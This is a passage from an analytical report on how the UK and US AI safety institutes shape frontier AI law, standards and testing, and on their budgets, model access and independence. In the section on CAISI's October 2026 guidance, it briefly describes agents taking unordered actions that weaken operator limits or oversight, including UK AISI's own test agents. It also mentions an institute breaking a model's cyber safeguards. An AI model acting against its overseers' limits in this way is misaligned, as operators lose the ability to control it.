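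The institute also relied more on the companies for its advice on this subject than for its advice on cyberattacks. According to a summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026), the directors drew on three years of their own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. They reported that Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, each researcher oversaw almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The directors acknowledged that many of the figures came from the developers' internal assessments.

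Burnham could have learned the first of those figures from Reuters, which reported it in September in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. The directors, who had tested the models and had nothing to sell, gave him their judgement of what such figures might mean. They also told him what could slow progress, including shortages of computing power and training data. He repeated the uncertainty along with the warning, unlike the ministers who wrote to businesses in April.

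UK AISI could check Anthropic's claims about hacking by giving Mythos Preview a network to attack. It can't check claims about how much research is done by AI inside a company unless the company gives it access. The directors warned Burnham that developers increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments might not learn what those models can do until much later.

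## Have the institutes shaped laws, standards and codes of practice?

A law could require developers to tell governments about powerful models that they use only internally. UK AISI and CAISI can't make laws, but they can influence the people who write laws, technical standards and voluntary codes.

It helps to grade that influence by how far it goes:

1. A text cites the institute's work.
2. The text adopts the institute's wording or method.
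3. The text binds the companies it covers.
4. Companies change what they do because of it.

An institute has made a difference only if its own wording or method ended up in a law, standard or code of practice that changed what companies do. It probably had no influence on a strict law that mentions it once in a footnote, and companies may ignore guidance that it wrote in full.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

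At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had negotiated with them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

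The British government had described most of these steps half a year earlier in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published shortly before the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. The document set out promising practices for frontier developers and accompanied a request that they publish their safety policies. One chapter, *Responsible capability scaling*, lists seven categories of practice, beginning with risk assessments before a company develops or releases a model. The table compares that chapter with the Seoul commitments and two later texts, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's frontier AI law.

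| | British document, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU code, July 2025 | California's law, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Set them in advance | Set them for intolerable risks | Define levels of risk and decide which are acceptable | Explain which thresholds the company uses |
| If safeguards fall short | Prepare to pause | Don't develop or release the model | Don't go ahead | Explain how safeguards affect the decision to release |
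| Outside checks | Get external verification | Explain what part outsiders play, if any | Get an independent evaluation, with some exceptions | Explain how the company uses outside assessors |
| Openness | Share details with governments and other companies | Publish the framework | Give the framework to the regulator | Publish the framework |

The Seoul commitments follow the 2023 British document closely but are firmer on one point. The document advised companies to prepare for a pause, while in Seoul companies promised not to go ahead. So the British government got its ideas into an agreement that most of the leading developers signed.

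UK AISI deserves less credit because the document came out before the institute existed, though its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, may have helped to write it. The ideas weren't new either, since Anthropic had published a policy with risk thresholds in September 2023 and METR, then called ARC Evals, was urging other developers to do the same.

The institute's own contribution is easier to see after the summit. In September 2024 UK AISI announced an invitation-only conference where companies and researchers would work on designing and implementing the promised frameworks. METR later counted 12 companies with published frameworks, only three of which had published theirs before Seoul. The timing suggests that the commitments were part of the reason the other nine published.

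Several signatories were still missing from METR's list, though, and publishing a framework does not mean that a company follows it. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes the commitments as voluntary, and no regulator can fine a company for breaking them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks with international risk management standards used in other industries and finds that they agree in some areas and diverge in others.

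### The International AI Safety Report

UK AISI coordinated the first version of the International AI Safety Report and hosted its secretariat. That version came out just before the Seoul summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the project, and independent experts wrote the text. The institute therefore deserves credit for getting the report written, but not for its account of the risks.

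The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it is unlikely to supply the wording of a law. Its *Second key update* (2025) describes the aim as providing scientific information to support policymaking. Legislators who disagree about what to do can start from the same account of the evidence. This may be valuable, but its effect on laws is very hard to trace, because a legislator who has read the report may draft the same clause as one who has not.

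### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are law, and signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. Most large developers signed, but Meta refused.

The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the code. Independent experts wrote the text after comments from about a thousand participants, and Bengio was among those who led the work. He also worked on the International AI Safety Report, which could explain some of the resemblance between the two documents, whether or not UK AISI influenced the code.

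The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. UK AISI's founding paper had named nearly the same dangers 20 months earlier, but the drafters would probably have arrived at a similar list if the institute had never existed. In July 2023, before that paper was published, the White House got leading companies to promise tests for biological and cyber risks and for models that copy themselves. The introduction to the AI Act also mentions most of the code's four risks.

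The Act requires the AI Office to take account of international approaches, so the drafters could have used British methods. That doesn't show that they did, and there is little public evidence that UK AISI contributed to particular clauses.

The answer changes if the AI Office itself counts as an institute, as some people think it should. It would then have the best record of any, since it organised the drafting of a text backed by law. But the office has that influence because it is a regulator, so its record can't show what a body without legal powers, such as UK AISI or CAISI, can achieve.

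### Guidance that CAISI wrote itself

CAISI wrote the American guidance on the misuse of AI models, so it clearly influenced the wording. President Biden ordered the work in 2023, and the first draft appeared in July 2024. The draft set developers seven objectives, including anticipating how people might misuse a model, protecting it from theft, and managing the risk of misuse before release.

A second draft followed in January 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order a few days later, and the guidance was still a draft when the institute was renamed that June. The guidance was never binding, and it is hard to tell which companies acted on it because Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks already covered much of the same ground.

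CAISI's newer guidance is more directly linked to its testing. On October 16, 2026, CAISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train or test AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) calls this the first government effort to advise developers on the risks of agents.

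The agencies defined a new kind of event, a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. The actions of UK AISI's test agents in July 2026 would probably qualify.

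The practices are fairly concrete. Operators should give agents only the access they need, assume agents will often find and exploit setup errors, and let an agent resume work only after confirming that the problem is contained. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies drew on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models and their safeguards, and on older frameworks for cybersecurity incidents. The White House had asked for such work in July 2025, so CAISI was carrying out a policy rather than persuading anyone to adopt one. It is too early to know whether companies have changed their procedures.

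### Standards for the cyber security of AI

British wording has also entered a European standard almost unchanged. In January 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a voluntary code for the cyber security of AI, with 13 principles that it had developed with the National Cyber Security Centre. That spring ETSI, a European standards organisation, used the code as the basis for a technical specification, and later for a full European standard. Both ETSI documents contain the same 13 principles.

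The department and the cyber centre did most of the work on the code, so this is not a model case of UK AISI's influence. Britain could get its wording into an international standard without relying on its AI safety institute. The institute may have advised on the drafts, but crediting it with the result would overstate its role.

### The laws of California, New York and South Korea

California passed its frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier, stricter bill. The vetoed bill named the US AI Safety Institute and would have required developers to consider its guidance. The law that passed instead requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice.

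That clause could still give CAISI's guidance some force. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, notes that standards are mostly voluntary but become binding when regulations refer to them. California's clause is weaker, because a company has to explain how it uses standards but can choose its approach. If people came to regard the October 2026 practices as a national standard, a company that ignored them might have to explain why.

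The law also deals with part of the problem that UK AISI's directors raised with Burnham. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state adopted the rule more than a year before the directors wrote their letter, so the letter can't have prompted it. The main influences were an expert group that Newsom had set up, campaign groups such as Encode, and Anthropic, which supported the bill.

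New York's law, the RAISE Act, came from two state legislators, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law, which therefore influenced it much more than either institute did. The act takes effect in January 2027, so it can't yet have changed much.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, about a month after the country's institute opened, so the institute can hardly have shaped the act. It may have more say over the detailed guidelines. The act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce the risks of those systems. It also gives the institute a basis in law.

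### Were the institutes made for setting standards?

In 2024 Fort argued that the institutes were unusually well placed to help write international standards. They had technical experts and the credibility of being part of government, and they already worked with one another across borders. They could also bring together companies and researchers at home and represent the public interest.

International bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are a slow alternative to the institutes. They work by consensus and typically revise a standard every five years. Industry largely leads them, and they sell most of their standards, while an institute can give its work away. Fort admitted, however, that the institutes' involvement in setting standards had been "fairly limited so far".

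Fort compared three groups of countries that might work together. The 11 signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a separate statement by governments at the 2024 summit, would have the expertise to write standards quickly, but few other countries would regard the results as legitimate. A group with both the United States and China would be slower but could agree on basics such as plans for responding to incidents. A group as broad as the ISO's AI committee would have the most legitimacy but would be slow and less expert. Fort thought the institutes could work in all three.

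So far, only a group similar to the first has formed. The United States launched the institutes' international network in November 2024. Its ten members are Kenya and nine of the 11 signatories. China is not a member.

The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its present name refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety, which fits its work. American, British and Singaporean experts led its first joint testing exercise in November 2024, which tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 model on general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts, and its performance in several languages. A second exercise tested models in ten languages, and the 2025 exercise covered agents. The members were trying to improve their testing methods, not to decide which models were safe.

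In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, promised that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models at the institutes' next meeting in July, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The network finished its first guidance document on time, and UK AISI wrote that it builds most notably on NIST AI 800-2, guidance from CAISI's parent agency. This is a good example of one institute's methods passing into another text, though a less impressive one because CAISI belongs to the network.

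The guidance falls short of what Fort had in mind. Fort's example of a standard for the first group was a safety threshold for frontier models, which would set the level at which a developer must consider a risk too high. The network's guidance covers how outside evaluators should run a test. It took about 20 months from the network's first meeting, which is fast for the ISO but slow given how quickly AI changes.

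Some of the members' accompanying papers could help people who write rules. The French institute advised evaluators with limited time and money to start by asking which decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The Singaporean institute explained how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it. These papers are still about measurement, and a regulator would have to decide what to do with the results.

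The institutes' methods also spread through software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted UK AISI's evaluation tools. Evaluators who use these tools also adopt some of the institute's methods, so the tools probably spread those methods more effectively than many guidance documents do.

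Cavanaugh and Camilleri also say that ten other countries set up similar bodies partly in recognition of UK AISI's success. The timing makes that doubtful, because governments agreed to create a network of institutes in May 2024, when the British one was six months old and had published little. The other governments were probably copying an idea that looked promising but had not yet been shown to work.

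### Who do the companies want to write the standards?

OpenAI took a view close to Fort's in September 2026, when it proposed developing international technical standards for frontier models through the institutes' network. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), the standards would include shared measures of how far AI is speeding up its own development, rules on when people must step in to review that work, and common ways to classify and report incidents. Governments would decide whether to put the standards into law. OpenAI said it was not proposing a licensing system for models or compulsory testing before release.

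A company might like the institutes for their expertise, or because the institutes can't force the company to do anything. OpenAI's proposal fits both explanations. OpenAI has a practical reason to want common standards, since different national rules for testing and reporting mean more work. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American institutes.

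Other company leaders wanted a different body to do the job. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a new one, backed by the American government and funded by AI companies. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI spoke well of the plan. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

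CAISI already tested models before release, so these plans suggest that the people it dealt with did not see it as the obvious body to set binding standards. That may reflect its small budget and weak position in Washington more than the quality of its work. The plans are still evidence against Fort's expectation that institutes would be central to standard-setting, at least in the United States.

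### Britain still has no frontier AI law

In July 2024 the new British government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models. People who followed the subject took the promise seriously. For example, the title of a December 2024 paper from AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, referred to "the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill".

No such law existed nearly two years later. In October 2026 the government was only considering how to use legislation to make companies report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The law firm TLT (2026) observed that British policymakers still favoured practical tools and risk management frameworks over prescriptive rules for AI. Britain had also not signed a joint statement by 20 countries and the EU calling for measures to control frontier models, although Canada,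 whose institute is much smaller, had.

The record so far gives little support to the idea that a good institute leads to good laws. Britain has the best-funded institute but no frontier AI law, while California and New York have passed laws without institutes of their own. South Korea passed its law when its institute had barely opened. These cases are too few to establish much, but politics matters more to legislation than the size of an institute does.

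UK AISI's job was to inform regulation, not to bring it about, so the lack of a law is not in itself a failure by the institute. But the institute may have made it easier for the government to do without one. When a member of parliament asked for a law that would let the institute delay dangerous launches, the minister pointed to the testing it already did. If voluntary testing lets a government look active while it puts off legislation, the institute's effect on lawmaking could be negative. One minister's answer is weak evidence of this, and the government had other reasons to hesitate, such as its relations with Washington.

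Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, says the institute is "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. It depends on companies for access, and might lose some of their goodwill if it campaigned strongly in public for binding rules.

### The October 2026 paper and the Manchester Compact

UK AISI's most direct attempt to influence the rules is *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on October 12. It sets out the practices and controls that the institute thinks frontier developers most urgently need. It says that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute is therefore shifting its attention away from tests just before release, which come too late for a model that causes trouble inside the company.

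The institute wants to work out best practice with developers and others, and hopes this will later inform formal technical standards. It says it is not trying to impose requirements. Before the paper could bind anyone, companies would have to agree on the practices, a standards body would have to adopt them, and a legislature would have to refer to the standard. The steps before legislation needn't take long, since the British code on cyber security became a European specification within months.

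The paper is part of a larger British plan. At the United Nations in September, Burnham said he would seek a single set of global principles and standards for AI during Britain's G20 presidency, as diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reported. On November 30 he named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that he wants leaders to agree it at their Manchester summit on November 27 and 28, 2027.

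The Prime Minister's Office listed four "guardrails" for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

UK AISI was to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026. The government has therefore given it a chance to write the first draft, which is often the most influential. But the guardrails are not unique to the institute. Amodei had called for independent evaluators and compulsory testing in an essay that November, and OpenAI had proposed common incident reporting in September.

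The compact needs the support of the United States and China, but Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, an enikos.gr article relaying a Politico report, says few people know what form the compact will take. It says Britain will probably avoid any major move in Miami and begin private talks instead. One senior figure told Politico that Britain might have to build something like a coalition of the willing.

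Britain has begun to find partners for that. In May 2026 UK AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to develop best practice for testing together, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. An agreement with Canada goes further, as the two governments will work on interoperable security standards so that each can recognise practices that meet the other's, according to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). Such standards could survive even if the G20 reaches no agreement.

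Nobody can yet say whether UK AISI's proposals will have any effect. But their effect should be easier to judge than that of its private advice to ministers, because the public will be able to compare its proposed standards with any text that governments sign in Manchester.

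## Are the institutes too slow or too weak to reduce risk?

World leaders will not sign the Manchester Compact before November 2027, and developers release new models every few weeks. Some critics conclude that the institutes can't keep up. Others say the institutes have too little money, or no legal power over developers. These complaints need different remedies. A bigger budget would pay for more tests, but it wouldn't require any developer to hand over a model.

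### Do tests keep up with releases?

Neither institute is known to have published how long it usually gets with a model before release, so any comparison has to rely on limited evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same day as Opus 5.5. The private red teams that OpenAI hired for GPT-5.6 worked for more than a month, and Hassabis's plan would allow up to 30 days for a review. If a developer released models three weeks apart, as Anthropic did, a test that long would still be running when its next model came out.

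To estimate how many tests it has to run at once, an institute can multiply the number of developers by the length of a test and divide by the time between one developer's releases. Suppose four developers each release a model every 21 days and a test takes 30 days. The institute would have nearly six tests running at once (4 × 30 / 21). If UK AISI's 100 or so technical staff did nothing else, it could put about 17 of them on each test. If a test took a week, the institute would usually have one or two running.

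This probably overstates the work, because many releases are smaller or cheaper versions of a model the institute already knows. The institute can also reuse the same simulated network many times. But new tests take a long time to build. UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. In that time, a developer that releases a model every three weeks would release about seven.

A lack of time limits some tests much more than others. UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, so even a short test can produce a useful finding. But a trial of whether novices can carry out a laboratory procedure with a model's help takes months, and a developer is unlikely to wait for it. The complaint about speed is therefore most serious for biological and chemical weapons, where the institutes would learn the most from such trials.

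A late finding about a closed model can still help, as CAISI's report on ChatGPT Agent did. But the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies people have downloaded, so an institute that finishes testing after release can do little except warn others.

Testing was also not the slowest part of Britain's response to AI hacking. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview in April 2026, about seven months before reports of AI-assisted attacks rose sharply. According to IBTimes UK, Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more of these reports in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the rise may have come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. A quicker test could have given the government a few more days of warning at most.

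Hiring more testers would let an institute examine more models at once, but it wouldn't give the testers more time with each model. The developer decides when to release a model, and an institute that can't delay the release has only the time the developer allows.

### Ten million dollars a year

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would give the centre a basis in law and $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously.

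The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI needed closer to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment to provide that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science and technology official, later told the committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said the experts it needed could earn more at private companies, and he wanted to recruit them for limited periods.

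The bill would give CAISI less than a quarter of the roughly $88 million a year that UK AISI gets, while Obernolte's amendment would have given CAISI slightly more than UK AISI.

A few searches found no published figure for what any developer spends on testing its models for danger, but OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 gives some idea of the scale. It used 700,000 hours of chip time for one kind of test on one model. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, or about seven weeks of CAISI's budget. Anthropic's initiative to secure critical software is worth more than $100 million, which would fund CAISI for over ten years at its present level.

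An institute doesn't need to match these sums. It can check some of a developer's work for much less than the work cost, and concentrate on tests that the developer neglects or that require secret knowledge. Still, $10 million limits what CAISI can attempt. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year including computing and overheads (another invented figure), the whole budget pays for 25 people.

Money and legal powers don't necessarily go together. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) describes a hearing where British regulators warned that statutory powers alone could not deal with the ethical harms of AI. At least 13 regulators have responsibilities that involve AI and already have legal powers in their own fields. UK AISI has a good budget but no such powers.

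### CAISI's changes of leadership

CAISI also lost three leaders in about a year. The White House pushed out Collin Burns after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Chris Fall, the third to leave, took over in April 2026 and resigned after three months.

The departures didn't stop the centre's technical work. CAISI's staff probably did much of their joint assessment of Kimi K3 without a permanent director, because Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the model three days before Fall confirmed his resignation. The centre also published its guidance on AI agents in October.

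The turnover may have done more damage to CAISI's influence. A director has to win the trust of companies that can refuse access and of officials who can ignore the results, which is hard in three months. Fall was in charge in June, when the administration restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and apparently gave CAISI's evaluations little weight. The system cards that credit no vulnerabilities to CAISI date from about the same time.

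The small budget could also explain why CAISI did less safeguard testing than UK AISI, and officials might have bypassed even a long-serving director. The turnover was probably partly a result of CAISI's weakness, since a White House that valued the centre's independence would be unlikely to have removed its chief within a week. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator would need to know whether developers gave CAISI less access after each departure, or whether experienced staff left, but this information isn't public.

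### Who got to test which models?

The institutes' lack of legal power matters more in practice if developers have often refused them access, but the public record of refusals is incomplete.

The first dispute followed the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where developers agreed to let UK AISI test new models before release. In 2024 Politico reported that the institute had been unable to get access to some of them. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up those reports that May, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the developer's reasons. But the committee was responding to what it called "suggestions" that access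 had failed, and its announcement did not name a company.

In January 2026, the government was still reluctant to say which companies had given UK AISI early access to their models. Google DeepMind had done so with Gemini 3, and an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on which models the institute was testing. Without a list of requests and refusals, outsiders can't calculate how often voluntary access fails.

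By then the institute was getting important models early, and in April it tested Mythos Preview. But the American restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June showed that a developer's willingness to share a model might not be enough for the institute to get access. In July the Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

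The best-documented refusal came in September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI but had given access to similar American organisations. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. De Zoete, the institute's director, later confirmed the main fact in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

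Anthropic's reason is not public. The Financial Times reported that unnamed British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before. At least one other American developer was therefore still cooperating.

Later that month Politico reported a broader restriction. Unnamed sources told Politico that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share the models they launched on September 22 with Britain until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official, also unnamed, said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company answered ITPro's request for confirmation, and UK AISI's spokesperson said only that the institute was continuing to work closely with both companies and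 the American government.

If the policy existed, it can't have completely banned sharing unreleased models with Britain, because UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. It may only have required American testers to go first. That would still weaken UK AISI, which could then have only a few days to test a model before its release, or none.

In October Narayan announced that UK AISI had access to the latest generation of models. He named only Gemini 4 Argon, so it was unclear whether the institute had received the models Politico wrote about. According to The Indian Express, ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan conceded, however, that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

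The evidence consists of one confirmed case, a model withheld in 2026, along with an unconfirmed report of several others and older reports that didn't name the companies. This is enough to show that Britain can lose access to an important model at short notice, with no legal way to get it back, but not that voluntary access usually fails.

### What two parliamentary committees concluded

Two committees of the British Parliament examined these weaknesses in 2026. On September 14 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* noted that developers dealt with UK AISI voluntarily and that the institute had no statutory power. Britain's regulators couldn't make up for this, because they had no power to test AI systems before release or to keep dangerous ones off the market.

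The human rights committee, made up of MPs and peers, wanted a single independent body with a basis in law to oversee AI. It would write codes of practice, require companies to be open about their systems, and punish those that broke the rules. Systems that posed a high risk to human rights would need approval in advance. Much of this concerned discrimination, privacy and automated decisions, which UK AISI does not cover, so the committee was asking for more than a stronger institute.

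The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, dealt with frontier models more directly. Its members called UK AISI's work "invaluable" and wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation and specialist staff behind it. But they listed three things that such cooperation does not guarantee:

- access to new models before release
- disclosure of incidents
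- action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe

The third matters most for reducing risk. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each developer set its own safety threshold and judged whether its own models met it. A developer could therefore release a model even if UK AISI considered it too dangerous.

The committee found ten gaps in British law and recommended an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the bill would create a regulator separate from UK AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or forbid a model's release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and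 the regulator would enforce the rules.

The government had not accepted either plan by the end of November. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline for answering the human rights committee passed without any commitments. In a letter to Byrne that September, Narayan (2026) had written only that the government was considering the full range of possible interventions. On November 30 Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, but companies remained free to decline.

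The government had said in January 2025 that it would give UK AISI a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It wanted this to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so the change might not have let UK AISI compel anyone.

### Would legal powers make the institutes more effective?

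Supporters of the present arrangement can point to Mythos Preview. UK AISI, which has no legal powers, was reportedly the only body outside the United States that could test the model's safety, while the EU's AI Office, a regulator, had no access. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the EU's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026. But a month after they did, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, so legal powers over a foreign company evidently don't guarantee early access.

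Compulsion might also make companies less candid. OpenAI shared far more than finished models with UK AISI in 2025. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but requiring its engineers to explain where they thought the weaknesses were would be much harder. They might say less if a frank answer could delay their launch.

A hypothetical example shows how large that loss would have to be. Suppose developers voluntarily share nine out of ten models, and testers with plenty of help find ten flaws in each, for a total of 90. A law gives the testers all ten models, but developers help less and the testers find only eight flaws in each, so the total falls to 80. The law increases the total only if the testers still find more than nine flaws per model. But under the voluntary system, the developer chooses which model to withhold. If it withholds the most dangerous one, the law could prevent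 more harm even if testers find fewer flaws.

Nobody has measured how much candour would be lost, but there are reasons to doubt that the loss would be large. Some company leaders, including Amodei, want binding rules, and a company that wants customers to trust its products would still have reasons to cooperate.

Voluntary access can make the testers less candid too. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so the companies keep working with them (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). METR is a nonprofit, but a government institute that depends on voluntary access could easily face the same pressure.

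Even people who want legal powers disagree about whether UK AISI should hold them. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes turning the institute into a regulator that would license frontier developers. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article in LabourList, also favours the institute as the regulator because it already has the technical expertise. The article proposes that the institute enforce a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humans.

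The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes making UK AISI a regulator. It recommends making AISI an independent technical body that works on the science of testing, international standards and support for outside assessors. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recommends that a flexible regulator oversee the most advanced AI development by setting broad principles instead of detailed rules that soon go out of date.

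The separate regulator proposed by the business committee looks like the best compromise, because UK AISI could keep working with developers while another body enforced the rules. But companies would speak openly with UK AISI only if they knew what it would pass on to the regulator. If any informal remark could be passed on, engineers would be as guarded with UK AISI as with the regulator. The law could require UK AISI to report serious dangers and keep the rest of what it learns confidential.

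A British regulator would still have trouble reaching the companies that matter most. The business committee acknowledged that firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop the majority of the most advanced models. Britain could keep an untested model off its market, but this would also deny the model to British businesses that might use it to find flaws in their own software. If Washington had told a company not to share the model, a British order to share it would force the company to disobey one of the two governments. British legal powers would therefore help most when a developer is reluctant to share a model but its own government doesn't object.

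The American government has jurisdiction over these companies, and it restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without giving CAISI any new powers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. They cite two legal scholars who consider such regulation by the president less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce safety testing.

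California could act sooner, since some of the largest developers are headquartered there. In November a panel appointed by Governor Newsom recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The panel also recommended independent testing by licensed auditors and suggested that the state might assign the auditors so that companies couldn't choose their own. Legislators would have to pass a law first, and they could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on December 7.

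## Are the institutes too close to AI companies, or mere safety theatre?

Critics worry about the independence of both safety institutes and private auditors. An institute may start to protect AI companies if it depends on them for access, works with them every week and hires their former employees. Harsher critics say the tests are safety theatre, meaning they look like protection but don't reduce any risk.

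The charge of safety theatre can be tested if it is clearly defined. An institute is theatre if its work changes neither models nor decisions but still reassures the public or wins companies credit for being responsible. An institute that changes nothing and reassures nobody wastes money, but it isn't theatre. An institute that gets serious flaws fixed isn't theatre either, even if ministers exaggerate what its tests prove.

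### Who has called the testing theatre?

The closest published version of the charge of safety theatre concerns an executive order, not an institute. The order, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, expanded voluntary government testing of frontier models. According to Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026), critics warned that it might offer "only performative reassurances" while changing little about how and when companies deploy models. Other critics of the order used the word "theatre".

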